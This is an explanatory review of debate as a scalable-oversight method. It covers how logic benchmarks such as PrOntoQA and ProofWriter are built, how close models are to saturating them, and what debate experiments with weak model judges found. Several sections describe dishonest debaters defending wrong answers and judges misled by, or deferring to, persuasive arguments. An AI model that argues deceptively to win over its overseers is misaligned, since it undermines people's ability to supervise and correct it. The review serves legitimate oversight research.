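# Saturated logic benchmarks and the capability gap between debater and judge

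## Why does a test of debate need a gap between debater and judge?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who could not reliably answer it alone decides which of them is right. Researchers often test the method with language models in all the roles, using strong models as debaters and a weaker one as judge. Some tests take their questions from logic benchmarks, which are sets of reasoning problems with known answers that a computer program can generate in any quantity. Strong models now solve many of these problems almost perfectly, and a judge that already has the answer gains nothing from an argument about it. The tests therefore depend on a capability gap, in which the debaters can solve problems that the judge cannot.

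Debate is one of a family of techniques for *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Developers currently shape language models largely through human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, but raters who cannot check the work can only reward work that looks right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists cases where raters may struggle. Checking a solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, checking a literature review takes a lot of time, and spotting a race condition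 in code (a bug that depends on which of two processes finishes first) takes careful reasoning.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest version, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't have to show the judge every consideration that bears on the choice, because each has a reason to find a flaw that defeats the other's answer. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat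 as an empirical matter.

The case for debate draws on an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they demand. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no replaces the human judge. Working alone on a question q, H can decide only problems that are easy to compute. With one adviser, who supplies a statement x, the answer is yes if there is an x for which H(q, x) outputs yes. This covers problems whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent as well, the answer is yes if there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) outputs yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns and perfect play, the same fast judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. The debaters in this argument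 have unlimited computing power and the judge has very little, so an experiment in which debaters and judge are equals does not test debate's central promise.

An experiment needs a baseline to show whether debate helps the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge, who can question the expert, decides whether to accept that answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which an adviser tries to persuade the judge whether or not the advice is true. Their human judges, answering questions about short stories they had not read, were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

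Consultancy is rather easy to beat when the consultant is forced to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore compares debate with *open consultancy*, where the consultant chooses its own answer and then argues for it.

In *direct answering*, a model solves the problem without an adviser, and its accuracy is its solve rate. Debate can beat consultancy by a wide margin without raising the judge's accuracy above its own solve rate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about prior beliefs: unless the experimenter knows what the judge believed beforehand, a correct verdict may reflect the debate or simply what the judge already knew.

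### A weak model for the human, an answer key for the expert

A full test of scalable oversight would need an AI system more capable than people and an independent way to know when it was wrong. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. Cotra's example is a group of non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a language model that has memorised a great deal of medical research, along with much outdated or debunked material.

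Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version without the experts, using multiple-choice questions that could be marked against an existing answer key. They also had to deal with overqualified supervisors. Each of their two tasks had five participants, and in each group one person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading questions) and also beat the model's best result. The researchers left both people out of the analysis because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. They acknowledged that removing such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails.

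Many debate experiments also replace the non-expert human with a weaker language model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did so in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to save money and iterate faster. Another reason to test with a weaker model is that it may be the real judge in practice, rather than a substitute for a human. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may naturally use a previous-generation model to judge the training of the next one.

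The newest evidence casts doubt on how well a weak model predicts what a person would do. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological developments before human and model judges. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Five larger commercial models judged the same debates without any instructions about what to believe, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. However, GPT-5.2 started at 84.9%, so the comparison with humans is uneven. A result with a model as judge is weaker evidence about people than about that model.

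### Thinking better and knowing more

A debater can have two kinds of advantage over a judge. A *capability gap* is an advantage in reasoning when both sides have the same problem in front of them. For example, a Go master finds a move that a novice looking at the same board would miss. An *information gap* is an advantage in what one side knows. A travel agent who has read the passport office's notice about delays has this advantage over a client who hasn't, even if the client reasons just as well. Showing the client the notice closes the gap.

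Debate is meant to work even when the debaters reason better than the judge. In 2018 researchers could not test this directly, because AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead. Their debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the six pixels were chosen in debate. Michael and colleagues also gave the debaters more information, by letting them read a story that was hidden from the judge. They chose fiction so that general knowledge would not help, and nearly all their judges started close to 50/50.

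Hiding material from the judge easily creates a large gap, but it lets the debaters win by supplying the missing evidence. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage over consultancy on reading questions weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from supplying evidence and had little to do with checking arguments. A judge overseeing a stronger reasoner will often have all the evidence and still not see what follows from it. To study that case, the experimenter has to show the debaters and the judge the same problem, so the gap has to come from a difference in ability.

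### What a ceiling does to the numbers

*Headroom* is the distance between the judge's accuracy when working alone and the best accuracy that help could give it. Suppose a judge working alone scores 98% on 128 questions, the number that Kenton and colleagues sampled for each of their tasks in 2024. Even perfect help could add only 2 points, which means two or three questions. The usual 95% interval around a proportion p from n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 128), or about plus or minus 2.4 points. The uncertainty in the judge's own score is bigger than the largest improvement debate could possibly make. (The formula is crude this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, which copes better with extreme proportions, runs from about 94% to 99%, and that rescues nothing.)

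Putting the same questions to the judge with and without debate controls for question difficulty, but the test is still weak when the judge makes few mistakes. Suppose debate corrects three mistakes and spoils no correct answers. If debate had no effect and each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. It takes six changes in one direction to bring that probability under 5%. A judge that errs on 2% of questions makes six errors in about 300 questions, and debate would have to correct all of them.

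If a judge scores 70% alone and the debaters score 98%, the gap is 28 points. The interval around the judge's score is wider here, about plus or minus 7.9 points, but the gap is large enough for a benefit from debate to be detectable. If debate closed half the gap, the judge would reach 84%. That 14-point rise exceeds the roughly 10 points that sampling noise could explain, even with a separate set of 128 questions for each condition.

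Limited headroom also affects the results of Carro and colleagues. The accuracy of one of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 92.9% to 96.0% after it read the debates. Its errors fell by over two-fifths, but with roughly 200 debates the change was not statistically significant (p = .16). GPT-5.2 had about twice the headroom, and its rise from 84.9% to 90.4% was just significant (p = .044). Concluding that debate helped one model and not the other would read too much into a difference that depends heavily on where each model started.

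### Judges too weak to use the arguments

A weaker judge leaves more room for debate to improve its accuracy, but a judge who is too weak can't benefit from the debate. Irving and colleagues expected such a threshold. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference, which the judge has to check. A judge who can't check it can only choose the debater who sounds better.

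A wide gap between debater and judge doesn't ensure that the judge can learn from a debate. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues considered one judge, Gemma 7B, probably too weak to learn much from any of the protocols. In the study by Carro and colleagues, all three small open models lost accuracy after reading debates when they judged without instructions about what to believe. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The human judges improved, although they and these models were the judges furthest behind the debaters.

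The format of the exchange seems to matter for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge and did slightly worse than debate with the stronger ones. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is suggestive at most. The proposed explanation, that following an agreed chain of steps is easier than judging between two sophisticated opponents, is still plausible.

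A judge can also be weak because it defers to the debater. Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which a critic agrees or disagrees with a proposed solution. Debate made no difference in two of their five pairings of debater and judge. In those two pairings, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and they summarised the critic's objection as testimony when they should have verified it.

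### Harder problems, weaker judges, and the appeal of logic

When the judge already scores near the maximum, an experimenter can find harder problems or use a weaker judge. Harder problems keep a capable judge in the experiment, which is closer to how oversight would work in practice, but the debaters may fail to solve them too. A weaker judge is easy to obtain but may turn out to be one of the judges just described.

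In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems that their debater had not yet mastered, and a smaller model as judge. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and overtook the judge early in training. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, whose model had largely saturated an easier mathematics dataset before training began. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which handicaps the debater and so leaves it room to improve. Suitable benchmarks are scarce. Elasky and colleagues surveyed those available and found that most were either saturated or had unreliable answer labels.

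Machine-generated logic problems looked like a way around the scarcity. A *generator* is a program that produces logic problems with known answers and adjustable difficulty. For example, a problem might have the premises that every bim is a lorp, no lorp is green and Tav is a bim, and the question might be whether Tav is green. The program derives the answer from the rules it used to build the problem, so a correctly written generator makes no labelling mistakes. Since bims and lorps don't exist, neither debater nor judge can remember the answer, and any advantage one has over the other has to come largely from reasoning. The experimenter can also increase the *proof depth*, the number of inference steps from the premises to the answer, which is two in this example but could be twenty. Each step is still small enough for a weak judge to check, which suits debate because it works by narrowing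 a dispute to one inference.

The experimenter needs extra depth to make a problem too hard for the judge but not for the debaters. The judge must still be able to follow the step the debaters end up arguing about.

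## How do PrOntoQA and ProofWriter work, and what did debate experiments find on PrOntoQA?

PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are older sets of machine-generated logic problems. Both let users choose the proof depth, and every provable answer comes with a correct proof. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used PrOntoQA as one task in a large test of debate with weak judges. They made its wrong answers by negating statements in the correct proofs, which may have made those answers easy to spot. Across the tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, judges did little better with debate than alone.

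### PrOntoQA: chains of invented categories

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to test whether language models reach answers by reasoning or by a shortcut. They kept the logic very simple so that a program could check a model's written reasoning line by line. Every problem uses a single rule of inference, *modus ponens*, by which g(a) follows from ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a). For example, if every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore.

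The program builds each problem in four steps:

1. It makes a chain of three to ten categories, each of which is a subtype of the next. A category can also have a property, such as being brown or not being kind.
2. It picks a category at random, puts a named individual in it, and walks up the chain until it has made the required number of inferences. The walk can end on a category or on a property.
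3. It turns each link and each property into an English sentence, such as "Every impus is a dumpus."
4. It turns the proof into a true-or-false query, a written chain of reasoning and a label. Half the time the query states the conclusion, and half the time it states the opposite.

One of Saparov and He's five-step problems has 18 premises, and the query is whether Alex is hot. Only six premises matter, and the proof runs as follows:

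1. Alex is a zumpus and all zumpuses are tumpuses, so Alex is a tumpus.
2. All tumpuses are wumpuses, so Alex is a wumpus.
3. All wumpuses are impuses, so Alex is an impus.
4. All impuses are dumpuses, so Alex is a dumpus.
5. No dumpus is hot, so Alex is not hot, and the answer is "false".

The premises also state that every yumpus is hot, although nothing connects Alex to yumpuses. Saparov and He add a distractor like this because, without it, the property in the query would appear in exactly one premise. A model could then answer by finding that premise and checking whether it contains "not", without following the chain. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model they tested in 2022, answered almost perfectly when there were no distractors.

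With the distractor in place, InstructGPT got the Alex problem wrong. It correctly inferred that Alex is a dumpus, but then used the premise that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the one the proof required, that dumpuses are not hot. This step was valid but didn't help answer the question. The chain of premises ended one category later, so the model made up a rule to continue, went through the chain again and answered "true".

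On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the model's steps were valid. When a proof failed, the model had usually first gone wrong by taking a valid step that did not lead toward the conclusion. It did well on one-step and three-step problems, but its accuracy fell to chance on five-step problems whose premises came in the reverse order of the proof. The smaller and older models in the study did no better than chance.

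A model like this is roughly the kind of judge a debate experiment needs, because it can usually check one inference but can't reliably find a whole proof.

However, the search that InstructGPT failed at is very small. Each category has one category above it and at most one property, so at each step the model can only move up a category or read off the property. In the Alex problem, only twelve further facts about Alex follow from the premises. A model that lists all twelve will find the answer, which helps explain why current models score so highly on such problems.

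Saparov and He also measured how much the invented names matter. With real categories in true relations, InstructGPT did much better, and its accuracy did not drop between three steps and five. It could skip steps because it had already learned, for example, that cats are mammals. With real categories arranged at random, so that a problem might state that all mammals are cats, accuracy was slightly below the level for invented names. Experimenters should therefore keep the invented names.

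### ProofWriter: facts, rules and the answer "unknown"

ProofWriter has a richer logic than PrOntoQA. Its rules can have several conditions, so a proof can branch, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the dataset with the paper *ProofWriter* and gave the same name to the model they trained on it. They took the dataset's design from RuleTaker, an earlier dataset described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020).

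The RuleTaker program first generates a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Some theories give attributes to people ("Bob is big"), and others also contain relations between animals ("the cat chases the dog"). The program then derives everything that follows from the theory and records the proofs. It discards theories that contradict themselves or don't reach the intended depth. Finally, it picks questions at each depth, balances the true and false answers, and translates everything into English with simple templates. A theory of maximum depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, or 24 for a depth of five.

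A shortened version of an example from Tafjord and colleagues has three facts and four rules:

- Charlie is blue, Charlie is big, and Erin is young.
- Anyone blue is kind.
- Anyone kind is young.
- Anyone big and young is quiet.
- Anyone young and not kind is big.

Proving that Charlie is quiet takes three steps. Charlie is blue and therefore kind. Anyone kind is young, so Charlie is young. The last step combines this derived fact with the given fact that Charlie is big, because anyone both big and young is quiet. A PrOntoQA proof never combines facts this way, because each of its rules has only one condition.

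Whether Erin is quiet depends on how the dataset treats missing information. The *closed-world* version treats anything without a proof as false. Nothing shows that Erin is kind, so she counts as not kind. She is young and not kind, so she is big, and since she is big and young, she is quiet and the answer is "true". In the *open-world* version, the lack of a proof that Erin is kind doesn't mean that she is not kind. The last rule can't be applied to her, and nothing else shows whether she is quiet, so the answer is "unknown".

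The open-world version leaves more room for debate to improve the judge's accuracy, because its answers are split evenly between true, false and unknown, so a judge who guesses is right a third of the time instead of half. It also divides the work between the debaters, since one who argues for "true" has to produce a proof, and one who argues for "unknown" can win by finding the broken step in it. To conclude "unknown" alone, a judge would have to rule out every possible proof, which is much harder than checking one step a debater has pointed to.

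The main datasets are called D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, after the maximum depth of their questions, and each has about 100,000 questions. The D5 test set contains about 2,000 questions at each depth from zero to five and about 8,000 that have no proof, so only a tenth of it needs five steps. The depth-zero questions only require looking up a stated fact. Sampling from D5 without filtering by depth will therefore give mostly easier problems.

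ProofWriter also shows that flaws in a generator can make its answer labels unreliable. Tafjord and colleagues had to rebuild the RuleTaker theories, partly because a bug had let through a few whose facts could have more than one valid set of truth values. Suppose the rules are that anyone who isn't blue is kind and anyone who isn't kind is blue. With no other facts about Bob, he could be kind and not blue, or blue and not kind. A debater could correctly defend either answer and still lose if the label gave the other one.

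Training on ProofWriter removes most of its difficulty. Tafjord and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter version of their model, small by current standards, on closed-world problems of up to three steps, and it got 98.4% of the D5 answers right. Debate would add almost nothing for a judge trained on this material, so the gap exists partly because the judge has not had that training.

After training on closed-world D5 problems, their larger model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 99.9% of the five-step questions correctly, but only 89.3% of its proofs for them were correct. A debater has to produce an argument as well as an answer, so answering nearly every question correctly doesn't guarantee that it can argue properly.

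Saparov and He released their code for generating PrOntoQA examples, but listed ProofWriter as having no public code for this. Experimenters can therefore make new PrOntoQA problems, but are largely limited to ProofWriter's published questions, which newer models may have seen in training.

### How Kenton and colleagues set up the test

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and one task combined text with images. The other five, which hid nothing from the judge, were PrOntoQA, school mathematics, general exam questions, graduate-level science questions, and questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The experiment did not include ProofWriter, so it does not show how well debate works with branching proofs and "unknown" answers.

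Both debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The four judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the strongest. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend one of them for three rounds. In each round the debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words. They could reason in private first, and submitted whichever of four drafts Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive. The judge then read the exchange and chose an answer, by default without writing out its reasoning.

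Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the consultant. Kenton and colleagues ran consultancy twice for each question, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. In direct answering, the judge saw only the question and the two options.

### Was the wrong PrOntoQA answer too easy to spot?

The original PrOntoQA queries have true-or-false answers, but the debaters in this experiment argued over which of two chains of reasoning was correct. The correct chain came from the dataset. Kenton and colleagues made the incorrect one by negating statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" or vice versa.

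Applying this rule to every line of the Alex proof changes the opening to "Alex is not a zumpus", which contradicts a premise. The judge could reject the option by looking up one sentence, without making any inference. If the rule changed only some lines, the judge would have more to do, but the chain would probably still contradict a premise or itself.

The correct option may be the bigger problem, because it contains the whole proof. In the original dataset, the hard part was choosing the right steps, which is where InstructGPT failed. Here the judge can read those steps even when answering alone. Deeper questions give the judge more lines to check but don't require it to find a longer proof, which undermines the main reason for using PrOntoQA.

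A better wrong answer would contain one plausible mistake. For the Alex problem, it could copy the correct proof as far as "Alex is a dumpus", claim that all dumpuses are yumpuses, and conclude that Alex is hot because all yumpuses are. Only the claim about dumpuses and yumpuses is made up. An honest debater could point out this mistake, which a careless judge could easily miss.

### What debate did for each judge

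Debate beat consultancy on the five text tasks with no hidden material, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a low bar. The comparison with direct answering came out differently for each judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better on its own than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse after a debate than on its own.

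Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges of middling capability, because they thought Gemma 7B was too weak and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all.

The evidence for even the small benefit is weak, because the result was significant for only one of the four judges (p = 0.037). If debate had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The tests weren't independent, since all four judges answered the same questions, so the figure is only a rough guide.

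These results pool all five tasks, so they don't show how debate affected accuracy on PrOntoQA alone. PrOntoQA supplied a fifth of the questions, so if debate raised a judge's accuracy by 10 points on PrOntoQA alone, the pooled figure would rise by only 2 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy could also have risen on the science questions and fallen on the logic questions.

Kenton and colleagues also analysed the runs in which the stronger model, as consultant or debater, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the five tasks, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judges tended to accept a consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued against the choice, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. The weaker judges lost more accuracy by rejecting right choices than they gained by rejecting wrong ones, so they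 were more accurate overall with the consultant.

A developer might reasonably prefer debate anyway. If judges nearly always accept the stronger model's answer, training on their verdicts will reinforce its mistakes. Debate reduces that danger, but it also leads judges to penalise some correct answers.

### What changing the format did

Kenton and colleagues then varied the format to see whether a poor setup had limited debate's performance. They cut the rounds from three to one and the drafts from four to one. They also let the debaters take turns and gave the judge six worked examples. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The judges often favoured the answer in a particular position, more so in debate than in the other formats, and repeating each debate in the opposite order didn't remove this bias.

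Kenton and colleagues call the lack of any benefit from extra rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, since the theory relies on debaters narrowing their disagreement from round to round. For PrOntoQA, a simpler explanation is that when both chains are shown from the start, an honest debater can identify the false line in the first round, so later rounds add little.

Letting the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't improve its accuracy either, and sometimes lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who write out their own reasoning disregard the debaters' better reasoning. Elasky and colleagues later saw the opposite problem, in judges who trusted a critic and stopped checking for themselves. Both are possible, since the two studies used different models and formats.

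The debaters' strength also mattered less when nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues paired debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro in single-round debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the hidden-article tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On the five open tasks, neither the debaters' persuasiveness nor the judge's accuracy varied much. There the judge could see the whole problem, so it depended less on the debaters, and it could solve many of the questions itself.

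### Why the judge got PrOntoQA wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about PrOntoQA. In 11 of these the judge made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

The other twelve debates were about common misconceptions, and they failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited that. Only one failed because of the judge's logic. PrOntoQA questions leave no room for interpretation, so researchers can usually trace a wrong verdict to a mistake in reasoning. This is an advantage of using logic problems to study debate, even if scores on them are too high to be useful.

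The PrOntoQA failures show that the wrong answers weren't always easy to spot. They also suggest that finding the flaw wasn't the main difficulty, since the debaters and the judge were the same model, and as a debater it often found the error. Some of the failures may have occurred because the debaters reasoned in private before writing, while the judge by default had to answer immediately. The pooled results for step-by-step reasoning count against this explanation, but they don't rule it out for PrOntoQA, where the natural way to check a chain of reasoning is to write it out.

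Kenton and colleagues picked these debates because the judge had failed in them, so the 11 out of 12 figure describes how the judge fails, not how often. The judge was also as capable as the debaters. A weaker judge might make the same kind of mistake more often, or it might fail to understand the objection.

### Prompted debaters and honest models

Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate without training them for it. The theory behind debate assumes debaters that have learned which arguments win by training on the judge's verdicts. Such training might teach a debater to press the one objection that a judge can't ignore, or to bury it. An experiment without that training can't show which would happen.

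The debaters had also been through ordinary safety training, which rewards honesty. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may make a model worse at defending a false answer. If the dishonest debater argues weakly, the judge's task becomes easier and debate looks more effective than it would against a debater that defended the false answer as well as it could. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful.

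But Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the comparison favours direct answering, because developers usually train and select models for that, and judging a debate is a less familiar task. They propose training judges on debates before comparing the two again. Unfamiliarity with judging could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy after reading arguments about questions it could often answer unaided. Training seems less likely to help much on PrOntoQA, as long as the judge already has the complete proof among its options.

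## How close to the ceiling are models on logic benchmarks?

Kenton and colleagues ran their PrOntoQA test with models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models score higher on most logic benchmarks. Whether a benchmark is still useful for studying debate depends partly on whether the weaker models that could serve as judges have improved too.

### Two kinds of saturation

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that researchers often confuse. *Ceiling saturation* occurs when the strongest two or three models score about 95% or more. *Discriminative saturation* occurs when most models score above about 90%, so that the benchmark no longer separates strong models from mediocre ones. In the paper's analogy, a school exam can still rank the other students if a few get top marks, but the teacher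 learns very little if nearly everyone gets an A.

Models with similar scores on one benchmark can score very differently on another. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored within 4 points of each other on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but their scores ranged from 35% to 94% on one proof-writing task in ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own benchmark.

A debate experiment can still work under ceiling saturation because it needs debaters that can answer correctly. If they score 99% and the judge scores 75%, there is a 24-point gap for debate to close. Under discriminative saturation, an ordinary judge also scores above 90%, so the gap is less than 10 points. The experimenter then has to find an unusually weak judge, which may not be able to follow the arguments.

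Proposer-critic debate is an exception, because ceiling saturation alone can ruin it. The proposer offers its own solution, and the judge decides whether it is right. A proposer that scores 99% produces about two wrong solutions in 200 problems, too few to show whether the critic helps the judge catch them. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by assigning one debater the wrong answer on every question.

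### PrOntoQA scores from 2023 to 2025

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA. They generated 300 problems, 100 each with one, two and three reasoning steps. The premises contradicted real-world facts and included distractors, which they consider the hardest conditions. They compared a plain baseline prompt with one that asked the model to think step by step and one that taught it to work forward from the facts until it reached the answer.

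| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Working forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 75% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 93% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 95.7% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 90.7% | 100% |

Some runs are incomplete, and o3's perfect score for working forward covers only 123 problems. Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-3 did no better than chance with the plain prompt.

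GPT-4 scored 98.7% in 2023, already close to the ceiling, with a prompt that taught it to work backwards from the question. No model from 2024 did significantly better than GPT-4 did with a worked example or a strategy to follow.

The bigger change since 2023 is that models no longer need the help. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 wrote an average of two tokens, little more than "true" or "false", while GPT-4o wrote about 300. McGinness and Baumgartner think developers had trained the newer models to reason step by step or told them to in hidden prompts. They attribute the further improvement in 2025 to training models to think at length before answering.

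Prompting also matters when choosing a judge. Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3% with the plain prompt, which suggests almost 27 points of headroom, but instructions on how to work through the problem raised its score to 98.3% without debate. An experimenter who measures the judge's solo accuracy with a poor prompt could credit debate with an improvement that better instructions would also have produced. The fair baseline is the judge's solo accuracy with the best prompt available.

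All the 2024 and 2025 models in the study scored above 90% when they worked forward from the facts. So PrOntoQA problems of up to three steps show both ceiling and discriminative saturation among large models. The study doesn't show whether small models would still make useful judges, because its small models only translated the problems for a separate logic solver.

Increasing the depth to five steps, the length at which InstructGPT struggled in 2022, doesn't seem to make the benchmark much harder. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes five-step PrOntoQA as nearly solved by strong prompting. Its experiments use 200 such problems only to check that a new reasoning method doesn't reduce accuracy. The June 2025 scores are the newest found for named frontier models, so there are none here for 2026 models.

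### The missing scores for ProofWriter

A search found no comparable history for ProofWriter and no scores from GPT-4 or later frontier models, although some may exist. The near-perfect scores that Tafjord and colleagues reported in 2020 came from models trained on the dataset, so they are little evidence of how well a general-purpose model would do when reading the problems for the first time.

Past scores on PrOntoQA are a poor substitute for scores on ProofWriter, because a model could follow single chains of reasoning nearly perfectly and still answer "false" when the correct answer to a ProofWriter question is "unknown".

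Scores may be hard to find because developers lose interest in old benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less often or not at all for later models. A missing score could mean that the benchmark is saturated or that nobody considered it important enough to test.

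An experimenter who wants to use ProofWriter should measure the debaters and the judge directly. The sample in *Prove What You Can* is a reasonable model. It has 225 problems, divided equally between depths of one to five and between the three possible answers, which avoids the many easy questions in the original test set. The dataset's stated depths seem reliable, since an audit in *Certify What You Plant* (2026) confirmed them.

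### Seven benchmarks and three frontier models

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on seven existing logic benchmarks, which do not include PrOntoQA or ProofWriter. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at their highest reasoning settings on 200 examples from each benchmark. Missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spread in points |
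|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| SATBench | 97.5% | 97% | 98% | 1 |
| FOLIO | 85% | 86% | 84.5% | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| DivLogicEval | 80.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 3 |
| LogicBench | 87% | 81% | 77.5% | 9.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81% | 79.5% | 69% | 12 |

The three models score between 97% and 100% on TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic. These benchmarks consist of logic puzzles. In TruthQuest, for example, the model has to work out who is lying. If one of these models judged debates about the puzzles, perfect help from the debaters could raise its accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

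The comparison shows ceiling saturation on these puzzles, but it can't show discriminative saturation because it includes no weak or middling models. A small model might still score 60% on ZebraLogic and benefit a lot from a debate. The three models also aren't equally able, since they differ by 32 points on the harder problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote.

With 200 examples, each question is worth half a point, so the best and worst models on FOLIO differ by three questions. The usual 95% interval around a score of 85% is about plus or minus 5 points. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that benchmarks with larger test sets tend to be less saturated. More examples could reveal smaller differences between models, but they wouldn't leave more room for improvement on TruthQuest, where the models already answer almost every question correctly.

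FOLIO and DivLogicEval are harder to interpret, since the models bunch together well below 100%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can be saturated below its nominal maximum, because the term describes how closely the top systems cluster. If the judge and the debaters all score 85% on FOLIO, the debaters have no clear advantage over the judge, and debate may have little to offer even though the judge is 15 points short of a perfect score.

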